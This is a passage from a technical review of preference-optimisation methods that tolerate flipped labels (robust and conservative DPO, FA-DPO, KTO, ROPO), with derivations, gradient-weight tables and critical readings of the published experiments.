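Robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to reach the same accuracy as DPO on clean data, the same factor as in the earlier counting argument. It needs more pairs because flipped labels make each pair less informative, and correcting the loss removes only the bias they cause.

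The theorem requires a known flip rate below one half and a reference model whose responses cover the relevant possibilities well. It also requires a log-linear model, in which only a final layer on top of fixed features is trainable. For full neural networks, the error bound contains a term that more data doesn't remove. The bound's hidden constants also grow roughly exponentially with the largest margin the model can reach, which is a problem because the loss rewards large margins.

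In the first experiment, GPT-2-large (a small early language model) continued the openings of IMDb film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for positive reviews. The researchers kept only pairs of continuations whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, selected 10,000 of them for training and flipped 40% of the labels.

| Method, after 1,000 updates | Mean reward |
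|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

Robust DPO matched training on clean labels, and conservative DPO did worse than no correction. The theory predicts that order. For a pair with an obvious answer, flipping 40% of labels reduces plain DPO's ideal preference to 60%. If conservative DPO also assumes a 40% rate, it shrinks that preference again, to 52%, and barely changes the model. Lowering β would undo part of the shrinkage for plain DPO, so some of robust DPO's lead may be due to the choice of β. The task is also easy, with a reward close to its maximum.

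The result was different when the researchers trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning. The conservative loss raised the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust loss raised it to 0.94.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained on HH without adding any flips. Robust DPO improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 24.3% over the starting model for GPT-2-large, compared with 22.2% for DPO and 18.3% for conservative DPO. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 51.2%, 45.8% and 39.2%. The researchers chose ε = 0.1 because it worked best for robust DPO and then used it for conservative DPO too, which favours their own method. It was also the lowest of the four values they tried, so a smaller one might have worked better.

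### When the assumed rate is wrong

Nobody knows the true flip rate of a real dataset, and the estimates discussed earlier run from about 5 to 40%. With unlimited data, robust DPO's ideal preference is (P′ − ε)/(1 − 2ε), and conservative DPO's is P′ + (1 − 2P′)ε. For the pair with a true preference of 80% and a true flip rate of 20%, they come to:

| Assumed rate ε | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
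|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 68% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 73% |
| 0.2 (correct) | 61% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 54% | no finite solution |

If the assumed error rate ε is too low, robust DPO corrects for only part of the noise, which is still better than no correction. Setting ε too high is more dangerous, because once it exceeds the share of labels that favour the less popular response, here 32%, the margin grows without limit even with unlimited data. The clearest pairs reach this threshold at the lowest ε, because few of their labels disagree. When labels flip at random, conservative DPO always underestimates the size of the preference, but this error is milder than an unbounded margin.

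Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, which means comparing models on held-out data. This can work even if the held-out labels are noisy, because uniform flips lower every model's measured accuracy without changing which model scores highest.

A single assumed rate can also be wrong because the error rate varies between pairs. In the earlier example, a label had a 45% chance of being flipped at a reward gap of 0.2 and a 5% chance at a gap of 3. Assuming 20% for both would correct the close pairs too little and push the clear pairs towards infinite margins.

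### FA-DPO: a separate flip probability for each pair

Flipping-Aware DPO, which Xu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, lets the rate vary. It treats labelling as two stages. An annotator first forms a judgement that follows the Bradley-Terry model, and something external, such as distraction or tampering, then reverses the label with a probability ε_x that depends on the pair. If p = σ(m) is the model's probability for the recorded label, the loss is

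−log[(1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p)]

This is the exact likelihood of a label that may have flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues considered the same loss with a fixed rate and rejected it as biased, because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. But Xu and colleagues prove that both losses have the same ideal solution if the flip probabilities are right. The difference is in the gradient weight, which is

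(1 − 2ε_x)p(1 − p) / [(1 − 2ε_x)p + ε_x]

| Estimated flip probability ε_x | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.01 | −0.30 | −0.05 |

At ε_x = 0.2, a pair whose label strongly conflicts with the model's preference gets a sixth of the weight of a pair on which the model has no preference. The weight peaks at a margin of −0.69 and falls towards zero as the margin becomes more negative. KTO also uses a redescending weight of this kind. FA-DPO therefore learns little from strong disagreement when it estimates that a label is unreliable, but more when it estimates that the label is sound. Above ε_x = 0.5, the weight is negative and training favours the response the annotator rejected.

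The correction then depends on the estimate of ε_x. FA-DPO estimates it with logistic regression on the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their implicit rewards. For each of these, the regression uses the pair's average and the absolute difference between the responses. Swapping the winner and the loser changes none of these features, so the regression estimates how error-prone a pair is without using its label as an input.

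Long or improbable responses count as possible signs of labelling error because annotators find them harder to judge. They may also be harder for the model to learn from. A pair with long, correct mathematical working could get a high ε_x because it is difficult, even though that difficulty also makes its label valuable.

Training alternates between two models:

1. The language model trains with ordinary DPO for a warm-up period.
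2. The flipping model updates its estimates while the language model stays fixed.
3. The language model trains on the corrected loss while the flipping model stays fixed.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat on new batches.

The warm-up matters because replacing p with 1 − p and ε_x with 1 − ε_x leaves the loss unchanged, so a model that reverses every preference can fit the labels as well as the correct one. Starting with DPO favours the correct solution as long as most labels are correct. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, the warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%, depending on how often training alternated between the two models. The proof that the flipping model converges assumes that the language model already predicts the true preferences, which is what the method is meant to achieve.

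In the main experiments, a randomly initialised logistic model scored each pair on the same kinds of feature, and the researchers reversed every label whose score passed a threshold. They gave FA-DPO only the length features, so that it couldn't match the noise exactly. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels reversed, Llama-3.1-8B scored as follows on clean test pairs and against the model before preference training:

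| Method | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.0% | 56.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 65.7% | 56.1% |
| Robust DPO | 64.0% | 55.9% |
| FA-DPO | 78.9% | 68.5% |

The two fixed-rate corrections made almost no difference here. They did help a smaller model, Pythia-1B, on HH_Golden, a version of HH with a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Reversing 10% of the labels cut DPO's win rate there from 87% to 34%, while conservative DPO scored 57%, robust DPO 83% and FA-DPO 89%. Such a steep fall at 10% is further evidence against the 2024 claim that only the noise rate matters, since these errors follow a pattern that the model can learn.

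That pattern also makes the test favourable to FA-DPO. The features fully determine which labels are reversed, and one logistic model generates the errors that another logistic model must detect. Human mistakes are unlikely to be so regular. If users prefer shorter answers to some questions, a flipping model that relies on length could also classify that preference as an error.

Xu and colleagues also trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback with no added label flips and all the features available. FA-DPO ranked 73.1% of test pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for DPO, but its responses were no better, with win rates of 66.9% for FA-DPO and 67.0% for DPO.

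## KTO, which gives little weight to extreme examples

FA-DPO reduces the weight of a disputed pair only where it estimates that the label is unreliable. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes a similar reduction for every example, without estimating the error rate. It also learns from single responses instead of pairs. Each response is marked desirable or undesirable, much like the thumbs up or down that users give a chatbot.

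Ethayarajh and colleagues based KTO on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under risk. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. They become less sensitive to further changes as the outcome moves away from that point, and they feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size.

### How the loss works

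KTO uses the implicit reward without the factor β, so r = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the model's own responses to the prompt. This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. With z = r − z₀, the value of a response is

v = λ_D σ(βz) if it is desirable, and v = λ_U σ(−βz) if it is undesirable

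The loss is λ_D − v for desirable responses and λ_U − v for undesirable ones, where the constants λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of response counts. Both are 1 by default, so standard KTO leaves out prospect theory's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains. KTO also replaces prospect theory's power function, whose exponent made training numerically unstable, with the logistic function σ.

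Computing z₀ exactly would mean generating new responses at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They treat the result as a constant when computing gradients. Including z₀ discourages updates that make a desirable response more likely by making many other responses more likely too, because z₀ then rises along with r and the loss hardly falls.

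Most public datasets contain preference pairs, so the researchers split each pair and assumed that the winner was desirable and the loser undesirable. They call this assumption naive, and it can create new errors. In the earlier example of naming a grey cat, "Pebble" lost to "Ash", so it would count as undesirable even though it is a good name, whereas a model trained with DPO would learn only that "Ash" is better.

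### The weight on each example

For a desirable response, the loss is λ_D(1 − σ(βz)). The slope of the logistic function is σ(1 − σ), so differentiating with respect to z gives

−βλ_D σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz))

For an undesirable response, the result has the opposite sign and λ_U in place of λ_D. Apart from those constants, the gradient weight is σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)) in both cases. It peaks at 0.25 when the response is at the reference point and falls towards zero on either side.

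| m for DPO, βz for KTO | DPO | KTO, one response | KTO, each response of an evenly split pair with margin m |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.105 |

The two middle columns measure different things, because m compares two responses and βz compares one response with the reference point. The last column therefore places the winner and the loser at equal distances on either side of z₀, so a pair with a margin of −4 has its winner at βz = −2 and its loser at +2. KTO gives each of them 42% of the peak weight, compared with 7% for a single response at −4. DPO gives the same pair almost twice the weight of a pair with a margin of zero.

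KTO gives equal weight to responses equally far from the reference point, whether they are on the right or wrong side of it, which limits how much influence wrong labels can gain. In the first section's example, the 20% of pairs with reversed labels ended up with 93% of DPO's total gradient weight. Under KTO, they carry 20% if the pairs split evenly around the reference point. KTO therefore prevents the errors from dominating late training, but it doesn't reduce their share below what it was at the start.

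Before training, r and z₀ are zero and every response has the full weight of 0.25. A mislabelled response loses weight only after training on other examples has pushed its r in the opposite direction from its label. If most labels share a bias, the correctly labelled responses may be the ones that lose weight, as described in the first section.

KTO's reduced weighting of extreme examples may also take a while to have any effect. A response at βz = ±1 still has 79% of the peak weight, so if most responses stay within one unit of the reference point, KTO gives them all similar weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that implicit rewards tend to be much smaller under KTO than under DPO, and they recommend a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high to compensate.

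### Ignoring errors or underfitting

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a response's contribution to the update tends to zero as z goes to plus or minus infinity, as long as the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. They note that this can help KTO avoid fitting errors, since a response labelled desirable may have a very negative implicit reward because the label is wrong. But such a response may also be hard to learn and necessary for recovering the true reward, and KTO then underfits. KTO reduces the weight of both the mislabelled leap-year answer and the correct shirt-price answer from the first section.

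A hard example can lose weight even if the model has not made it less likely. Suppose a desirable response is exactly as likely as it was under the reference model, so that r = 0. If the model has changed enough elsewhere for z₀ to reach 40, then z = −40. With β = 0.1, βz = −4 and the response has 7% of the peak weight. The estimate of z₀ from mismatched pairs is sometimes too low, which would delay this effect.

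The suggested remedy is to lower β and train for more epochs (full passes through the data). Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 moves a response at z = −40 from βz = −4 to −2, which raises its weight from 7% to 42% of the peak. The gradient is also multiplied by β, which has halved, so the response's contribution triples. On a 200-token response with z₀ at zero, z = −40 means that the model gives each token about 18% less probability than the reference model does, on average.

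Lowering β restores just as much weight to mislabelled responses at z = −40. It also lets the model move further from the reference model, and if z grows to −80 as a result, βz is back at −4. Training for more epochs has a similar drawback. A response with 7% of the peak weight needs about 14 passes to accumulate the weight of one pass at the peak, and those passes make a large network more likely to memorise wrong labels.

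The paper partly tests the first half of the remedy. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, for one epoch on UltraFeedback. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 45.0% to 53.5%, and lowering it again to 0.01 raised accuracy to 54.0%. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the scores at the same three settings were 51.8%, 52.6% and 49.8%. The gains from the first reduction would fit the idea that a high β causes underfitting, but the second reduction barely improved the GSM8K score and lowered the BBH score. Since β also controls how far the model moves from the reference model, we can't tell from these scores whether hard examples caused the change. Whether such examples are worth learning at all depends partly on the model, a question that Selective DPO addresses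 directly.

### Why random flips cancel out

KTO has another source of robustness that doesn't depend on extreme examples. Suppose each mark is reversed with probability ε, and λ_D = λ_U = λ. The expected loss for a truly desirable response is

(1 − ε)λ(1 − σ(βz)) + ελσ(βz) = ελ + (1 − 2ε)λ(1 − σ(βz))

The first term is a constant, and the second is the clean loss multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The same holds for undesirable responses. If the flip rate is below one half, random flips therefore shrink the average update without changing its direction. Robust DPO also removes the bias from random flips, but it requires the flip rate as an input. KTO doesn't, because it gives correct and reversed marks on the same response equal weight.

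As with robust DPO, this cancellation holds only on average, and it fails if the network memorises individual labels. It also requires equal values of λ. For a dataset with ten undesirable responses to every desirable one, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D to between 10 and 15. At λ_D = 15, training pushes a truly undesirable response down with weight 1 − ε and up with weight 15ε. Above a flip rate of 6.25%, the upward push is stronger, and training makes bad responses more likely on average.

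### When labels contradict each other

Ethayarajh and colleagues also compare the two methods on a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B, where a majority p of the labels favours A and the rest favour B. DPO's loss for the prompt is

−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u), where u = β(r_A − r_B)

It is lowest when σ(u) = p. Solving for the model's probabilities gives

π(A)/π(B) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) · π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)

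DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of producing A over B by a factor that depends on the size of the majority preferring A. If the reference model is more likely to produce B by more than that factor, B remains more likely after training.

| Majority for A | Factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 58 |
| 80% | about 1 million |

The factor of 58 is a ratio between the probabilities of whole responses, so for two 200-token responses, a difference of about 2% per token is enough to produce it. In such cases, DPO's implicit reward still ranks A above B, as the majority does, but the trained model stays close to the reference model, as the RLHF objective requires.

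KTO's loss for the same labels, with equal values of λ, is

λ[1 − (2p − 1)(σ(βz_A) − σ(βz_B))]

This falls as z_A rises and as z_B falls. The current version of the paper concludes that each KTO update makes A more likely relative to B. The version published at ICML 2024, *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization*, made the stronger claim that the optimal KTO model "will strictly produce" the majority's response. Its proof let the two rewards vary freely and did not account for z₀ changing with the model.

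For example, suppose β = 0.1, p = 0.6, and the reference model gives B a probability e^100 times that of A, which is a factor of about 1.65 per token for 200-token responses. A model that produces A and B equally often has βz = +5 for A and −5 for B, and its loss is 0.80λ. For a model that always produces A, the KL divergence equals A's implicit reward, so βz for A is 0 and the loss is 0.90λ. Always producing A therefore can't be optimal.

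The revised statement holds in this example because KTO does not differentiate through z₀, but the statement describes only the direction of each update. By the time A is e^50 times as likely as it was under the reference model, βz for A is about 5 and A's weight is below 3% of the peak. Training has almost stopped by then, although the model still favours B by a factor of e^50. KTO's practical advantage is therefore much smaller when the reference model's preference for B is extreme than when it is moderate.

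The same property that helps KTO here can also make the model lose information about how divided people were. In DPO, minority labels gain weight as the model moves away from them, until the two sides balance at a margin that matches the split in the labels. In KTO, labels on both sides always have equal weight, so there is no such balance, and a 51% majority pushes the model in the same direction as a 99% majority, only more slowly. This problem is separate from whether siding with the majority is fair to the minority.

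### The gains over DPO

The paper's main evidence comes from the same Zephyr-β-SFT model, trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The last column below is for a variant that uses the value function log σ, which levels off for gains but not for losses. With this function, a desirable response gets DPO's weights of 0.98, 0.50 and 0.02.

| Test | Before training | DPO | KTO | KTO with log σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
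| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 42.5 |
| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 43.2 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 36.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate judged by GPT-4 Turbo) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 7.4 |
| Average of six tests | 35.9 | 36.1 | 39.9 | 36.4 |

The log σ variant, which changes the shape of KTO's value function, scored 11.0 points lower than standard KTO on GSM8K and 9.4 lower on BBH, and it lost nearly all of KTO's average lead over DPO. This is the paper's best evidence that the low weight on extreme examples matters, because the variant uses the same single responses. The effect isn't uniformly good, since standard KTO scored five points below the model it started from on TydiQA, but the log σ variant did not.

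Two other changes help narrow down the cause. With a linear value function, every response always has the same weight, and BBH accuracy fell to 6.1%. Random flips cancel for that loss too, so cancellation alone doesn't make a good objective. Fixing z₀ at zero lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH.

Splitting n pairs gives KTO 2n examples, so at the same batch size it takes twice as many updates as DPO. *Humanline* (2025) doubles KTO's batch size to avoid this when comparing the two methods. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead kept only one response from each pair. KTO still scored 50.0% on GSM8K and 49.9% on BBH, so the extra updates don't explain most of its lead over DPO.

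Human judges also preferred KTO. Two copies of Mistral-7B were trained on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers, one with KTO and the other with DPO. Annotators then compared each model's answers to 214 prompts with the dataset's own answers. They preferred the KTO model's answers in 72.9% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 62.1%, a statistically significant difference. When GPT-4 judged answers to a larger set of prompts, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant.

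KTO and DPO did not differ significantly on the Pythia models, which have 1.4 to 12 billion parameters. KTO did significantly better on Llama-7B and Llama-30B, but only without the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. Without that step, DPO's responses became much longer and often rambled into invented conversations, while KTO's stayed about the same length. That difference may be unrelated to wrong labels.

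None of these experiments added label noise. Ethayarajh and colleagues inferred that KTO benefits from ignoring noise, because real feedback is noisy and its formula gives little weight to extreme examples. The UltraFeedback results fit that explanation, but Yeh and Li's filtering tests give it mixed support, since one filter made DPO worse on that dataset and another made it better.

*Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) gives a reason other than label noise for DPO to fail. In its dataset of calls to software tools, the good and bad responses often differ in a single parameter value. DPO's update is the gradient for the good response minus the gradient for the bad one, and these largely cancel when the responses are nearly identical. A dataset with many such pairs could favour KTO even if every label were correct, particularly if the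 two responses in a pair fall in different batches.

### Tests with flipped labels

Direct tests of KTO on flipped labels are rare. Studies of noisy preferences mostly compare variants of DPO. For example, *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flips 0, 20 and 40% of labels. Its baselines for direct preference training are DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO, IPO and Dr. DPO, and do not include KTO.

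The closest direct test comes from research on privacy. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment*, deliberately corrupt labels before they leave the user's device, so that nobody who sees the data can be sure what the user preferred. Each user ranks a list of responses, and the top part of the list counts as desirable. The standard technique, randomised response, flips every mark with probability

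1 / (1 + e^(b/2))

where b is the privacy budget and a smaller b gives more privacy. A budget of 4 flips 12% of marks, and a budget of 1 flips 38%. The researchers' own technique uses the ranking to concentrate the flips near the boundary between desirable and undesirable, so that the best and worst responses usually keep their correct marks.

They trained Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B with KTO on both kinds of corrupted data. Their technique had the better average score for both models at every privacy budget, with a larger advantage for the smaller model. Flipping fewer marks doesn't fully explain this advantage. For lists of eight responses with four marked desirable, which the paper simulates, the technique's formula gives an average flip rate of 13% at a budget of 4 and 36% at a budget of 1, almost the same as randomised response.

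So the harm to KTO depends on which labels are wrong, whereas Gao and colleagues concluded in 2024 that this did not matter for DPO. The result also counts somewhat against the idea that KTO ignores wrong labels. KTO should give little weight to reversed labels on clearly good or clearly bad responses, because a trained model should disagree with those most strongly, but they still did more harm than reversed labels near the boundary. Chen and colleagues did not train DPO on the same corrupted labels, so KTO may still withstand them better than DPO would.

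Nishimori and colleagues tested the shape of KTO's weighting without testing KTO itself. Their sigmoid loss applies the same curve to the margin of a pair, so its weight is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), or 0.018, 0.25 and 0.018 at the three margins. On HH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had these win rates:

| Labels flipped | DPO | Sigmoid loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5 | 85.8 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 81.8 | 84.4 | 2.6 |
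| 30% | 81.5 | 83.9 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 79.6 | 82.1 | 2.5 |

The sigmoid loss did better at every flip rate. Its lead roughly doubled when the researchers added noise, but didn't keep growing between 20% and 40% flips. Standard deviations across ten training runs were between 1.1 and 1.5 points, so the benefit is probably real but small. A ramp loss, which gives no weight beyond a fixed margin, led DPO by 3.3 points at 20% flips but by only 0.1 at 40%. Cutting off extreme pairs completely seems to help less when errors are common, perhaps because the model then separates wrong labels from correct ones less accurately.

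### Less favourable comparisons

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025), which proposes a competing method called PRO, repeated the UltraFeedback comparison on a Mistral-7B model. It reported each method's best results across several values of β.

| Test | DPO | KTO | PRO on the same kind of single-response labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 19.80 | 14.60 | 21.48 |
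| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 18.36 | 17.39 | 20.46 |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 5.52 | 5.98 | 6.06 |
| ARC (science questions) | 61.77 | 55.38 | 59.81 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 19.22 | 25.69 | 30.13 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.45 | 41.00 | 42.72 |

DPO scored higher than KTO on AlpacaEval 2, ARC and TruthfulQA, but lower on MT-Bench and IFEval. The AlpacaEval result reverses the one Ethayarajh and colleagues reported, although most of DPO's lead disappears after adjusting for length. PRO's scores also show that training on single-response labels can work well without KTO's value function.

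KTO clearly beat DPO on HH with Pythia-6.9B across the range of β. But at β = 0.1, the default that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, KTO's average response length grew from 113.6 to 235.6 during training and its win rate fell by 6.64%. DPO also produced much longer responses in this test, and its win rate also fell. KTO's stable response lengths in the original paper therefore don't carry over to every model and dataset.

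KTO also performed badly when the researchers discarded 99% of the desirable responses. Its win rate was 22.56%, and the model often repeated meaningless tokens. When they discarded 99% of the undesirable responses instead, the win rate was 48.33%. Ethayarajh and colleagues had earlier removed up to 90% of the desirable responses from Llama-7B's data, using a higher λ_D to compensate, and KTO still outperformed DPO.

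The low weight on extreme examples may contribute to failures like these. If training accidentally makes an undesirable response much more likely than it was under the reference model, its βz becomes large and positive. At βz = +4, KTO pushes the response down with only 7% of the peak weight. DPO pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels, so it would keep pushing against the mistake, but it would push just as hard if the label were wrong.

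## ROPO and Hölder-DPO, which suppress pairs the model disputes

KTO gives little weight to extreme examples but keeps all of them in the training set. ROPO (Robust Preference Optimization) and Hölder-DPO reduce the weight of pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts, then use that disagreement to decide which pairs to discard. Neither needs a second model or a trusted set of clean labels, so both rely on the model being right more often than the label when the two strongly disagree.

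### How ROPO trains and filters

Liang and colleagues alternate between training the model and cleaning the data:

1. Train the model with a loss that limits the influence of labels it contradicts.
2. Compute the loss of every pair and drop the share ρ with the highest losses (20% in the main experiments).
3. For each dropped pair, sample three new responses to the prompt and use them to build a replacement pair.
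4. Repeat.

The first two steps tackle a single optimization problem. If ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on pair i for a model with parameters θ, and wᵢ is the weight of that pair, the problem is to choose θ and the weights to minimise

(1/N) Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ), subject to 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1 and Σ wᵢ = ⌊(1 − ρ)N⌋

The fixed total stops the weights from all shrinking to zero. Fractional weights are allowed, but the best solution never uses them unless two losses are equal. Suppose a low-loss pair has a weight below 1 while a higher-loss pair has a weight above 0. Moving a small weight δ from the second pair to the first keeps the total the same and lowers the weighted sum of losses by δ(ℓ_high − ℓ_low). Such a transfer is possible until the pairs with the lowest losses all have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, so filtering is the exact solution for a fixed model.

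Training the model with fixed sample weights lowers the objective, and so does choosing new weights for a fixed model. The objective can't fall below zero, so its value must converge. But convergence doesn't show that the dropped labels were wrong, and the argument doesn't cover the third step, which changes the dataset.

That step exists because a pair with a bad label can still have a useful prompt. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination. The method pairs each new response, always as the loser, with each of the two original responses, and adds the candidate pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. This can create new errors. In the leap-year example, a model that correctly answers 366 every time would get a replacement pair in which a correct answer lost.

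### DPO's loss plus a sigmoid

ROPO's loss comes from choosing a gradient weight first and working backwards. The weight is

c σ(−m)[1 + ασ(m)], where c = 4α/(1 + α)²

Multiplying out gives cσ(−m) + cασ(m)σ(−m). The first term is DPO's weight multiplied by c, so it comes from the loss −log σ(m). The second comes from the loss σ(−m), whose derivative with respect to m is −σ(m)σ(−m). Up to a constant, the full loss is therefore

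c[−log σ(m) + ασ(−m)]

The main experiments use α = 14, so the sigmoid counts for 14 times as much as DPO's loss. The factor c sets the largest possible weight to 1.

| Margin m | DPO | ROPO, α = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

ROPO's weight falls to a floor of c as the margin becomes more negative. The floor is 0.25 at α = 14, 0.49 at α = 6 and 0.12 at α = 30. In the earlier example, where the model ranks every pair in its true order by a margin of 4 and 20% of labels are reversed, the reversed pairs carry 54% of ROPO's total weight, compared with 93% for DPO and 20% for KTO. The loss alone leaves wrong labels with a lot of influence, which ROPO relies on the filter to remove.

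### Why the sigmoid tolerates random flips

The sigmoid loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always add up to the same number, because σ(−m) + σ(m) = 1. Any loss with this symmetry tolerates random flips. If ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = C, the average loss at flip rate η is

(1 − η)ℓ(m) + ηℓ(−m) = (1 − 2η)ℓ(m) + ηC

As long as η is below one half, the flips only shrink the loss and add a constant, so the ideal solution stays the same. Random flips cancel in KTO for the same reason. DPO's loss lacks the symmetry, since its values for the two possible labels add up to 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 4.04 at a margin of 4. Flipped labels therefore penalise large margins and pull the ideal preference towards 50%.

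The sigmoid's ideal solution is stable but extreme. If more than half the labels for a pair favour one response, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the ideal preference is 100% even when people were almost evenly divided. The DPO term makes the solution slightly less extreme. With α = 14, the ideal preference under ROPO is 88% for a pair whose labels split 60 to 40 and 98% for one whose labels split 80 to 20, compared with 60% and 80% under DPO.

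If a 60–40 split comes from random flips on a pair with an obvious answer, 88% is closer to the truth than 60%, but if it comes from people who disagree, 88% exaggerates the majority. The loss treats both cases the same. Liang and colleagues keep some of DPO's loss partly for this reason, arguing that softer preferences could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

### Can the loss tell clean pairs from flipped ones?

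Filtering by loss works only if flipped pairs have higher losses than clean ones, and Liang and colleagues argue that DPO makes this difficult. When 30% of a dataset's labels are flipped and the true preference for a pair is 60%, DPO's ideal solution gives the correct label a probability of 54% and the flipped label 46%. If the model's probabilities are off by more than 4 percentage points, a flipped pair can have a lower loss than a correctly labelled one. The sigmoid loss has ideal probabilities of 100% and 0%, so the flipped pair still has the higher loss with errors of up to 50 points.

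This comparison makes the sigmoid look better than it is, because the sigmoid's ideal values are also much further from where training starts. A model that can't rank a pair is 4 points from DPO's target and 50 points from the sigmoid's. In both cases, the condition only requires the model to favor the correct response in each pair.

For any given model, ROPO's loss and DPO's loss also rank the pairs the same way, since both fall as the margin rises. ROPO's filter therefore drops the pairs with the lowest margins, and it would drop the same ones if it used DPO's loss. Any advantage of ROPO's loss must come from how it affects the model during training.

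Liang and colleagues found evidence for such an advantage when they trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR with some labels flipped. Among the 20% of pairs with the highest losses, 60% had flipped labels under ROPO, compared with about 34% under DPO. The other 40% of the pairs that ROPO would drop had labels that had not been flipped. Some of those labels may have been wrong to begin with, but others may have been correct labels on hard pairs, which the filter would also drop.

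### What ROPO gained

The researchers trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, TL;DR and Alpaca Comparison, a set of instructions with responses that GPT-4 scored. They flipped 0, 20 or 40% of the labels at random. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, or with the preferred summaries in TL;DR.

| Model and dataset | DPO, no flips | DPO, 40% flipped | ROPO, no flips | ROPO, 40% flipped |
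|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 82.7 | 91.1 | 87.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8 | 65.8 | 75.4 | 74.0 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0 | 49.6 | 79.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1 | 44.7 | 55.9 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8 | 35.2 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

When 40% of labels were flipped, ROPO lost at most 3.4 points, which the paper describes as a decrease of up to 4%, while DPO lost 4 to 22 points. ROPO also beat IPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO in every condition. However, the paper's formula for conservative DPO gives the larger weight to the reversed label. If the code did the same, the comparison with that method is unreliable.

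With 20% of labels flipped in TL;DR, Llama-2-7B's win rate under DPO fell from 42.4% after the first epoch to 39.2% after the third, while under ROPO it rose from 58.4% to 78.0%. This is consistent with DPO starting to memorise wrong labels in later epochs and ROPO largely avoiding memorising them.

Liang and colleagues take ROPO's large lead on TL;DR with no added flips as a sign that the original labels contain a lot of noise. But the lead may also come from ROPO's replacement pairs, which teach the model to rank its own output below the dataset's summaries, because the test compares the model with those same summaries. Tests of ROPO's individual components could have helped to separate these explanations, but they used only Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, where ROPO and DPO performed almost equally without added flips.

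| Method | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Loss, filtering and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

With 40% of labels flipped, changing the loss added 3.7 points and filtering added another 1.7, so these numbers don't support the paper's claim that filtering is the most effective part. With no flips, the new loss scored 1.4 points below DPO, which suggests that DPO's large weights on disputed pairs are useful when most labels are correct. Each score has a sampling error of about one point because the test set has 805 prompts, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. DPO's score without flips also comes from an already published model, not one the researchers trained.

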